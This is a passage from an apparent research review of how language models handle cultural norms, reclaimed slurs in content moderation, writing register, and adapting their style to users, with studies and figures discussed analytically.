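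Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, and badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often participants named vulgarity as the likely objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, but call this explanation provisional because there were so few behaviours. Their suggestion fits the idea that text preserves norms people argue about better than norms they follow without comment. Norms about ordinary talk, which matter for a chatbot, seem to belong largely to the second group.

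When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings resembled those they gave for the United States. The US profile was the closest of the 90 for three models and the second closest for the other. But the ratings given by real Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness. So each model defaulted to its own picture of America, which differed somewhat from Americans' actual ratings.

These failures could reflect missing knowledge or prompts that did not draw it out. On a subset of scenarios, asking in the local language closed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, so the English prompts had evidently left some of the models' knowledge unused. But the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. None reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

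The survey is also limited because, in the average society, 70% of the participants were students, though asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its performance. The study did not ask people to guess the norms of 90 countries, which most would probably do badly. The models' performance is poor for an assistant with users everywhere, but perhaps not by human standards.

### The same word from different speakers

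The questions in every test so far included the place, and often the country. They could leave out the speaker because most people would answer "May I shout in a lift?" the same way whoever asked. With slurs, the answer depends on who is speaking.

A slur insults people for belonging to a group. Members of the group sometimes start using the word among themselves, which linguists call reclamation. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds. Pride reclamation makes the word an acceptable name for the group, as has largely happened with "queer". Insular reclamation makes it a sign of camaraderie between members, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group. A gay man can greet a gay friend with a word that would be an attack if a stranger used it. In the terms of Leibo and colleagues, the two speakers would answer "what kind of person am I?" differently.

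Using a word also differs from mentioning it. "Cats hate rain" uses the word "cats" to talk about animals, while "'Cats' has four letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Someone who writes "a man on the bus called me a" followed by a slur mentions the slur without calling anybody by it. A filter that only looks for the word, like the blocklist that removed so much African American Language (AAL) from one training corpus, catches uses and mentions alike.

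Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied both distinctions together. They collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, choosing ones that contained slurs and that an automatic tool had scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates with a gap for the slur, and filled each gap with various slurs. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

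The annotators labelled 15.5% of posts harmful if written by a member of the group and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. Part of that gap comes from the instructions, because most of Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm applied only to outsiders. The annotators were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it, or objected to somebody else's use of it, and more often marked such posts as uncertain.

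The researchers then gave the posts to three language models of the time, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When GPT-3.5 had no information about the author, only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful if a member of the group had written them. The choice of slur also affected the models more than the annotators, explaining at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments.

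Some posts showed that their author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". Both annotators recognised 464 posts as written by a member, and nearly all of these were harmless coming from a member. GPT-3.5 made little use of such clues, since its scores imply that it still flagged more than half of these posts as harmful.

### Two audits from 2026

Dorn and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and their annotators agreed with one another fairly well. Two later audits dealt with slurs against three communities. Annotators in the first agreed much less, and the second reused their answers to test newer systems.

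Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word, and the f-word that targets gay men. Some posts came from Twitter and others from research datasets, which include invented examples. They recruited 21 annotators from the communities these slurs target, mostly through networks for AI researchers. The annotators said whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming the post's author belonged to the targeted group. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, first if its author belonged to the group and then if not.

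The audit compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that many platforms have used to detect abusive comments. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Distance is the average gap between Perspective API's score, from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| | B-word | F-word | N-word |
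|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the slur is reclaimed | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Agreement on reporting a member's post | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on reporting an outsider's post | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Perspective API's distance, if the author is a member | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Perspective API's distance, if the author is an outsider | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Perspective API gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, as though every author were an outsider. It therefore treats Black users who write the word to their friends the way the annotators thought outsiders should be treated.

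The agreement figures are very low, but one of them is misleading. Alpha corrects for chance, so it can fall to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer. That probably explains the −0.06 for outsiders' use of the n-word. Perspective API gave these posts high scores that were close to the annotators' answers, which could only happen if most annotators usually wanted the posts reported. The disagreement about whether a slur was reclaimed looks more genuine. The annotators found that question difficult because in many posts they could not imagine the word as reclaimed. They also struggled with a separate question about the word's context. One reader thought a tweet referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

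In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same 300 posts to eight newer systems, four of them general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four of them moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They compared the systems' outputs with the annotators' majority judgment on whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

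No system agreed with the majority much better than chance. For the three slurs combined, Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as alpha, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than almost all of the systems. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

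Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail Black communities most, but the n-word results alone do not establish this. The systems agreed least with the majority of annotators on that slur, but the annotators also agreed least with one another on it, and no system can reliably match a majority that is close to random. The behaviour of WildGuard and Perspective API is better evidence, because a system that treats every use of a word as an attack will misjudge some uses, however they are interpreted.

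The basic prompt also put the models at a disadvantage because it did not mention the author, whereas the annotators had assumed that the author belonged to the group. A model that answered "derogatory" might have been right if the author were an outsider.

A second prompt supplied this assumption, along with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Because the prompt added the author's group and the definitions together, the experiment cannot show which mattered. The models' explanations now repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and left out most of their earlier comments on each slur.

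ShieldGemma received a different addition, a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its score improved considerably, but mainly because it became more lenient towards all posts, including those the annotators considered derogatory.

Stronger models than these are available. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the three open general-purpose models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The audit fairly represents the tools that platforms might use, but it doesn't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do.

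### Whether to tell the model who wrote it

Dorn and colleagues tried the simplest way of telling models about the author, which was to add a sentence saying whether the author belonged to the group. On members' posts, GPT-3.5's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful posts it caught with the share of its flags that were right, rose from about 0.3 to 0.39. Four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.47. On outsiders' posts, the added sentence alone raised the score from 0.72 to 0.81. Mistral got worse on outsiders' posts, however, so a model also has to know how the author's membership affects whether a post is harmful.

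Platforms seldom have a statement of who an author is, and the nearest thing is often a profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether profiles help. Nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in posts in Italian, Spanish and English. For Italian and Spanish, they could also use the author's biography. When teams tried a system with and without the biography, adding it lowered the score in more than half the cases, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid", so the result mainly shows that profiles often don't reveal the author's identity, and is weak evidence that knowing it wouldn't help.

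Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer the missing information by having a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author was part of the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on those guesses. Combining the second model with a slur detector produced no significant improvement in either language. The combined system also labelled some plainly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would clear out gay people. Tedeschini and Fasulo suspect that the guess about the author may have outweighed the words of the post, but they could not confirm this.

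They also acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the risk of stereotyping, and say they used the guesses only for training. Chance and colleagues go further and oppose any prediction of writers' identities to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. This seems right, especially for sexuality and gender identity. A list of users who are probably gay is dangerous in many countries, even if a platform keeps it only to avoid deleting their jokes.

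Even a correct and freely given label would leave many cases open. A trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as belonging to gay men. Whether that person is a "member of the group" depends on how one defines the group. Members also sometimes use these words to insult each other. The annotators' agreement was low even though the question told them to suppose that the author was a member, so they must have been missing something besides the author's group. Who the listener was and how well the two knew each other probably mattered too.

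Chance and Chang recommend that platforms send such cases to human reviewers and involve the communities in writing the rules. That avoids profiling, but it is slower and more expensive, and the reviewers will disagree, as the annotators did.

The slur results should not be set directly against the models' success with American manners. The systems were mostly weaker, and the people they had to match agreed much less. But there is also a limit that a stronger model would share. Using the annotators' figures from Dorn and colleagues, the chance that a typical post is harmful is

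P(harmful) = 0.155 × P(member) + 0.824 × P(outsider).

If the author is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the answer is 49%. If the text makes it 90% likely that the author is a member, the answer falls to 22%. A better model can find more clues in the post, but when there are none, the best answer is still 49%, however well the model understands both groups' norms. A chatbot can then ask its user, but a filter that receives a single post has to decide without asking.

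## Continuing a text in its own register

A model can know what language suits an occasion and still write in the wrong register, such as a condolence letter that sounds like a brochure. One way to test what models write, rather than what they know, is to give a model the opening of a human-written text and check whether it continues in the same register. This requires a measure of register that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how a text sounds.

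### Scoring a text

Most of this research uses a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. He counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as contractions and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. He then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of features that tend to occur together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many instances of "I" and "you" and relatively few nouns. Biber found six of these groups, called dimensions, and named each after what its features seem to do in a text.

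| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like a chat between friends | Informational, like an official report |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("over there") | Explicit reference ("the clinic that opened in May") |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Information added as the speaker goes along | Information planned and packed in beforehand |

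To score a text on a dimension, researchers first convert each feature's count into standard deviations above or below the average, so that common features don't swamp rare ones. They then add the values for features typical of one end and subtract the values for those typical of the other, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains. Here is a simplified version of dimension 1 with three features and made-up counts per 1,000 words. The standardised values are in brackets.

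| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Letter to a friend | Hospital policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 10 | 20 | 50 (+2) | 0 (−0.5) |
| "You" | 10 | 20 | 40 (+1.5) | 0 (−0.5) |
| Nouns | 180 | 40 | 140 (−1) | 260 (+2) |

Nouns count against involvement, so the letter scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 and the policy scores −0.5 − 0.5 − 2 = −3. The real dimension has many more features, which spreads the scores out. In lecture slides from the National University of Singapore (2004), face-to-face conversation scores about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction near 0, and official documents between −15 and −20.

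### The second half of a human text

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied this method to 16 models, some with several settings. They had each model continue the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a varied corpus of recent British English, and compared its continuations with the real ones on all six dimensions.

People don't keep to exactly the same style throughout a text either. In BE21 the later parts scored on average 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 than the openings, which means they were more informational. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by a measure of how much the human texts varied between their two parts:

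b = mean(real continuation − model's continuation) / SE(real continuation − opening),

where SE is the standard error. They calculated *b* for each dimension and combined the results into one overall score, the square root of the sum of the squares.

A small shift can get a high score, because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the two parts of a text typically differ by 5 points and there are 400 texts. The standard error is then 5/√400 = 0.25, so a model whose continuations are off by 2.5 points on average gets a score of 10. But 2.5 points is only half the typical difference between two parts of the same text. A high score therefore shows that the shift is consistent, but a reader might not notice it.

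Most models shifted English texts in similar directions. Their continuations were more informational than the originals (dimension 1), less abstract (dimension 5) and more explicit in their references (dimension 3), often by a very large margin on the last. The models matched the originals fairly well on narrative (dimension 2) and on how planned the information seemed (dimension 6). Persuasion (dimension 4) is harder to judge because the human texts also shifted considerably on it.

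Dimension 3 is especially relevant to whether text can teach register, because a writer who says "over there" assumes that the reader shares the setting, and training corpora often leave the setting out. The OpenAI base model davinci-002 still did very well on this dimension, so a model can learn to write this way from text alone. This is evidence against blaming pretraining for the models' overly explicit references.

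The best model overall, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was also a base model. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. Milička and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a memoir about the word "hope". Llama continued it in the same plain, slightly rueful voice, whereas the instruction-tuned GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that was "brave, grounding, life-giving".

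Instruction tuning did not affect all genres equally. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with its completion mode, which simply continues a text, the differences on the first two dimensions were mainly in fiction. Journalism and academic writing hardly changed. (The completion mode isn't a true base model, since it had also had some post-training.)

The researchers repeated the test in Czech, using eight dimensions that linguists had derived for that language. The models matched the originals well on the first two, which measure how dynamic and how spontaneous a text is. On the others, most of them moved in the same direction:

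- Their texts were more cohesive, kept more to a single theme, and were more general.
- They looked forward more often than back, and were more factual and less concerned with attitudes.
- They contained fewer of the forms that Czech writers use to address the reader.

The best overall score in Czech was close to 40, only slightly better than the worst scores in English. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Czech was scored on eight dimensions and English on six, which would make the Czech total about 15% higher even if the shift on each dimension were the same. The Czech originals were also more consistent, so the same shift counts for more. But some models, including davinci-002 and Llama 3.1, could not write usable Czech and either repeated themselves or lapsed into English. The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is therefore essentially a result about English.

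### Which features differ

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had used a similar design on a larger scale. They gave models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and compared the 500 words each model wrote next with the original continuation. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Llama 3, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They discarded texts that any model refused to continue or answered unusably, which left 8,290.

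In their study, GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in a novel but odd in a news report or a television script. The instruction-tuned Llama models had similar habits, while the base versions used most features at close to human rates. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

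A base model can match the human rates for a register better on average and still produce some text that nobody would want to read. One of the Llama base models wrote "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

### Describing the situation instead

A text's first 500 words give the model plenty of evidence about its register. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that a model can just continue the patterns in front of it, so the continuation test mostly measures pretraining. The test is therefore useful for studying what pretraining teaches, but it is a poor guide to how a model writes when a user describes a situation and asks for something suitable.

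Nieth and colleagues therefore described the situation in their prompts and left out the original text. They asked seven instruction-tuned open models for texts in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. The prompts for conversation, for example, described the speakers, topic and setting.

They also replaced the comparison of averages, which can hide errors that cancel out. A model that made every novel too formal and every contract too chatty could have an average shift of zero. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole collections of texts using a similarity score, which is close to 1 for two texts with similar counts of Biber's features and close to 0 for very different ones:

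MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between human and model texts).

If the two collections have the same spread of features, the terms cancel and the result is zero. Two samples of human texts from the same register rarely differed by more than about 0.0025.

Every model was further from the human texts than that in every register. The gap was especially large for conversation, where all seven models were less involved than real speakers. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped a little, but never enough to bring a model within the human range. The ranking of the models also changed with the register, which a single score for "human-like" writing would have hidden. Models from the Qwen family were closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in academic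 writing and how-to articles.

The result for conversation is partly an artefact of the task. The human texts are transcripts of people talking, whereas the models had to invent a transcript from a description. A person given the same description would probably write something like a play, with fewer false starts than real speech. A fairer comparison would include human writers given the same prompts.

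The prompt for short stories also began each model's answer with "Certainly, here is my answer:". That phrase is typical of an assistant rather than a storyteller, and it may influence what the model writes next. Rewording the prompts for conversation changed the scores but left the ranking of the models almost the same.

Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these models tend not to follow instructions, so their study can't show whether a base model knows which register suits a described situation. One could test this by making the description part of a document, such as the heading of an interview transcript, and letting the base model continue the text.

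### Approximation and caricature

The method used in the earlier tests to compare registers can also test whether a model matches the language of a social group. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions from communities they classed as lower or upper in socioeconomic status. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text. One prompt asked only for a completion, another also asked for the same style, tone and diction, and a third added the writer's supposed status. They then compared the completions with the originals on 94 measures, including Biber's 67 features, sentence structure and how concrete the words were.

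Asking for the same style made little difference. Stating the writer's status made a larger one, but the models often exaggerated the contrast or got it backwards. Three measures from Reddit show the range of results:

- **Pronouns and adverbs.** People in the lower-status communities used more of both. The models' completions followed this pattern, though not in the same proportions.
- **Word length.** Upper-status writers used slightly longer words. The models used words of similar length for both groups until the prompt stated the writer's status. Then all four used shorter words than the real lower-status writers and longer words than the real upper-status ones.
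- **Length of the text.** Upper-status writers wrote shorter posts. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer ones for them, especially when told their status.

Bassignana and colleagues call this "approximation or caricature". The caricature may come from the label. People seldom describe themselves as having "lower socioeconomic status", so a model has probably seen the phrase mostly in writing *about* poorer people. That would teach it a stereotype more readily than a way of speaking. They didn't test this explanation.

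The main weakness of the study is that the researchers inferred the writers' status from their topics, using forums about poverty and frugality for the lower group and hobbies such as golf and sailing for the upper group. These topics are unreliable signs of status, since many well-off people are frugal and some golfers have little money. People also write about these topics in different registers. A post about falling behind on rent is likely to be a personal story, full of "I" and verbs, while a post about golf clubs may be a request for technical advice. Some of the apparent differences between social groups may therefore be differences between situations.

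Bassignana and colleagues checked their groups against earlier evidence that people with higher incomes write text that scores as harder to read. The scores differed in the expected direction, but on one common scale the averages were 7.04 and 7.18, about a seventh of a school year apart. Only 31 of the 94 measures differed reliably between the two groups on Reddit. If the groups' own writing differed this little, small differences between the models' completions are a minor failure at most.

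The models also had only 25 words to work from, which may be weak evidence about a writer. When evidence is weak, a good predictor should stay close to what is typical of writers in general. Giving one model, Gemma, up to 80 words changed little. At 80 words it matched the upper-status writers somewhat better than the lower-status ones, but a result from one model on one platform is weak evidence for a general bias towards richer people's style.

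### Whether post-training is responsible

Base models match a text's register better than post-trained models do, which suggests that pretraining teaches a wide range of registers and that post-training narrows what a model writes without necessarily erasing what it has learned. At least three other explanations are possible.

Base models received only the text to continue, but instruction-tuned models also received instructions. Milička and colleagues told them to write at least 5,000 words. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its English style moved a long way from its style with a short prompt and became more like that of newer models. Some of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models could therefore come from the prompts. But without instructions, the tuned models tended to treat the text as a problem to solve, for example by summarising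 or rating it, and that tendency is itself a result of post-training.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, used the openings of *New York Times* articles to compare base models from before late 2023 with newer instruction-tuned ones. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and, especially, of word types, while the journalists' own writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The older models used a wider range of word types than the journalists did, so more variety does not always mean a closer match. The newer models were also given a different prompt and in most cases came from different model families, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The Llama comparisons are much better evidence of that effect because the base and tuned versions belong to the same generation.

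Newer base models may have learned from synthetic text written by chatbots. Milička and colleagues note that davinci-002 predates this contamination. Yet in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human writing best, and they could not rule out that it had learned from such text. Nieth and colleagues found that the Qwen models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, were often among the closest to people. So synthetic text doesn't necessarily reduce a model's range, though the amount and kind may matter.

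The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its scores on these clustered around −30 on dimension 1, which is more informational than a typical official document. Part of its worse average therefore comes from these failures rather than from a general change of style.

Further training can also widen a model's range again. According to *llm style*, an annotated reading list, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) greatly reduced the differences between models' tweets and people's by training the models on real tweets. The training may have recovered registers the models still had, but it may equally have taught them something new.

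On balance, the evidence that post-training narrows English style is fairly strong, mainly because two studies found the same pattern in matched Llama models. It is less certain how much of the effect comes from the training itself and how much from the prompts that go with it.

### Models of 2026

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. They measured features that make text harder to process, such as long strings of nouns. These features overlap with register but are not a measure of it. They also translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, to see whether more ordinary wording would carry the same meaning. Most of the leading models' original sentences had rarer word combinations than the translations.

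Translation software tends to replace unusual wording no matter who wrote it, so comparing related models is more informative. In the Olmo 3 family, the effects were small for the base model, larger for the instruction-tuned model, and largest for the model trained to reason. This extends the Llama pattern to a newer family. However, the base model wrote only essays, while the others also held conversations.

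Newer models are sometimes better. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them. Developers can evidently change how post-training affects a model's style.

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, offer a different explanation for models' formality. They counted expressions of obligation and found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, used words like "should" and "have to" less often than people. The gap depended on the genre; in answers to questions, for instance, models used "need to" at least as often as people. Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the formal, edited prose in pretraining corpora.

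If that were the whole explanation, base models should also be too formal, but Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama's base versions used most features at close to human rates. However, Hart and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions, and a few words like "should" could follow a different pattern from Biber's features as a whole. Counting those words in the existing Llama continuations would be an easy way to check.

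## Adjusting to an addressee, and deciding whether to speak

A model that continues someone's text can stay in the writer's register, but a reply often needs a different one. Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives the message "hey dads troponin came back high lol what happens now". The reply could adjust to the writer in three ways:

- It could copy the writer's style, which means a line or two in lower case with an "lol".
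- It could adjust to what the writer knows. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and someone who has read the word on a test result may not know that.
- It could use a style that suits the relationship, here between a hospital and a patient's worried child.

A reply that copied the writer's style would be a bad one. It would use "troponin" without explaining it, and it would include an "lol", which is probably just nerves from the writer but would sound callous from a hospital. If the writer turned out to be a nurse, the chatbot could drop the explanation but would still need to be tactful.

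### Copying the partner's style

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether models converge, meaning that they write more like the person they are answering. The study used 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, half base and half instruction-tuned. The 2,707 conversations came from everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. In each one, a model took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. The researchers compared the model's replies with the turn just before, and did the same for the human lines it had replaced and for randomly chosen lines.

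Blevins and colleagues measured length, function words such as "the" and "not", repeated names, and the share of words that were new. With 16 models and three sources, each measure gave 48 comparisons. In most of them, the models' replies resembled the previous turn more than a random line did. The models converged more than the people had in 38 comparisons on reusing words, 30 on length and 17 on names. The instruction-tuned models generally converged less than the base models, which often brought them closer to people, though they repeated names more. The researchers suspect that convergence comes from pretraining, because a document by one author tends to keep to one style.

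Some of the over-convergence may come from the method. The score for length was

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two turns. If an interviewer asks a question of 20 tokens and the guest answers in 80, the score is 0.4. The researchers limited models' replies to 40 tokens, and a 40-token answer to the same question scores 0.67. Turns in the radio interviews averaged 48 tokens, and it was there that models converged especially strongly on length.

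A model's fixed habits can also look like a response to its partner. In 47% of its replies, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the person it had replaced. It used words like "and" so often with everyone that it often failed to match partners who had used few or none, and so it scored as under-converging.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, allowed for such habits by measuring how much more often than usual a reply contains a feature when the previous message contains it:

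P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it).

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and two older versions of ChatGPT. These are the average scores in English, with two sets of conversations between people for comparison.

| | Function words | Frequent nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
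| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages tested, and neither consistently converged more as a conversation went on.

The figure for nouns partly reflects ChatGPT's task, since anyone who explains how to prune a plum tree will use the word "tree". Length probably matters too, because the measure is only whether a message contains a word. The English WildChat conversations were about 20 times as long as the everyday dialogues, so ChatGPT's replies had many more chances to repeat a user's nouns.

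Users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people converge towards each other. However, *Mind the Gap* (2025) suggests that people may write to it in a different style because they know it isn't human. Blevins's measure would not detect this difference, since its only baseline is each user's own usual rate when writing to ChatGPT.

### Shared words and dialect

Everyone uses function words and common nouns. Chatbots are much less likely to copy features that mark a speaker as belonging to a group.

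Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and rewrote each in several other varieties without changing the content. One request in African American Language (AAL) mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The researchers measured how much a model's replies to the original and a rewritten version of a request differed in dialect features, ignoring phrases repeated from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means the user's dialect made no difference.

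The base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, scored 0.17 on British spelling and 0.02 on AAL. After training on preferences between answers, its scores fell to 0.06 and about zero. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 on AAL, but between 0.12 and 0.50 on Nigerian Pidgin. The trained OLMo model seldom used AAL features unasked, but when Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used them at 57% of their rate in authentic text.

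It is harder to say whether this default is a fault. A reply in standard English may seem distant, but Giles found that listeners can also feel patronised by a speaker who converges too far. Kou and colleagues leave the decision to the speakers of each variety.

They also found that training a model to match its users can easily produce a caricature. They gave a small model pairs of replies in which the preferred one used AAL or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Convergence barely changed until these pairs made up a third of the data. In one run, the model's Singlish replies then used the trained features about nine times as often as the users had, and in every run the model used dialect in replies to people who had written standard English. Adding pairs that penalised these two errors nearly eliminated them. The model still used some dialect when users asked it for standard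 English, and the method worked much less well on a larger model.

### What the listener knows

In 1987 the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others did not. Participants could tell almost immediately how well their partner knew it, and they adjusted their descriptions to that knowledge. For example, a stranger may need to hear "the tower with the pointed steel top" where "the Chrysler Building" is enough for a New Yorker.

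*Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* adapts this task to language models. In the first experiment, the prompt described the user as familiar or unfamiliar with the city in the pictures, either New York or San Francisco. The models wrote longer descriptions for users who didn't know the city and used more proper nouns for users who did, as people do. Isaacs and Clark's speakers had to work out what their partner knew from questions like "Which one's that?", but the prompt gave the models this information. The result is good evidence that models can use information about what a listener knows, but the experiment didn't test whether they can infer it.

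People also shorten their descriptions when they keep talking to the same partner. By the third mention, "the tower with the pointed steel top" might become "the pointy one", which works because both people remember the longer version. In two further experiments, the models also used fewer words as the conversation went on. But this seemed to depend on whether the user's messages got shorter too, which suggests the models were partly matching the length of those messages rather than tracking what the user had learned. The paper attributes the pattern to training data and reinforcement learning, not to an inherent drive to save effort.

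A cleaner test would keep the user's messages the same length and vary only whether the user had shown they understood. If the model shortened its descriptions only for users who had shown they understood, copying could not explain the shortening.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that earlier studies found models don't become more concise with a repeated partner the way people do. Its method trains them to do so in repeated games about images, using both success and cost as signals. This makes sense because giving long descriptions tires people, while nothing comparable pushes a model to be brief unless training supplies it.

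### Age and gender from a voice

Speech gives a model information that typed text lacks, such as the speaker's apparent age and gender. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models that accept spoken input respond to these two traits. The main tests used synthetic voices.

One test gave a model a spoken sentence and asked it to choose a continuation from options that either fitted or contradicted a stereotype of the speaker's group. From the voice alone, Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped option for elderly speakers 53% of the time, which is close to balanced. When the prompt also stated the speaker's age, this rose to 85%. The model could identify elderly voices 88% of the time when asked, so its answers were balanced largely because it didn't use the age it could detect.

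Another test told the models to suit their answers to the speaker. For gender, they chose between products such as a men's razor and an otherwise identical women's razor. From the voice alone, the models chose the right product for men 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. All of them did well when the prompt stated the gender. For age, they had to answer in a style meant for either a child or an adult. Spoken questions made them favour the child's style whoever was speaking. Compared with typed questions that gave no age, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points for children and fell by 47 for adults.

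An explicit label therefore made the models better at adapting when asked, but also more prone to stereotypes when not asked. Ambilduke and colleagues count adaptation to age or gender as appropriate only when it is requested. That seems about right for gender, but it is too strict for age, because a five-year-old who asks why the sky is blue won't also ask for short words. The four-year-olds in Shatz and Gelman's study simplified their speech for toddlers without being asked.

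It may be more useful to ask what the adaptation is based on. An assistant that slows down when an old man asks it to repeat something is responding to him, while one that slows down as soon as it detects an elderly voice is acting on a belief about old people. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because using simpler words on hearing a child's voice also relies on a belief about a group. But most five-year-olds do need simpler words, while many old people don't need slower speech, and the old man may reasonably feel insulted by a wrong guess. Ambilduke and colleagues left out a separate category for elderly speakers in the adaptation test because any special style for them would have assumed something about their abilities.

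Age and gender are also a poor guide to the relationship. An elderly caller to a bank might be a confused customer or the bank's former chairman, and you can't tell which from the voice alone.

### Telling a model that people are watching

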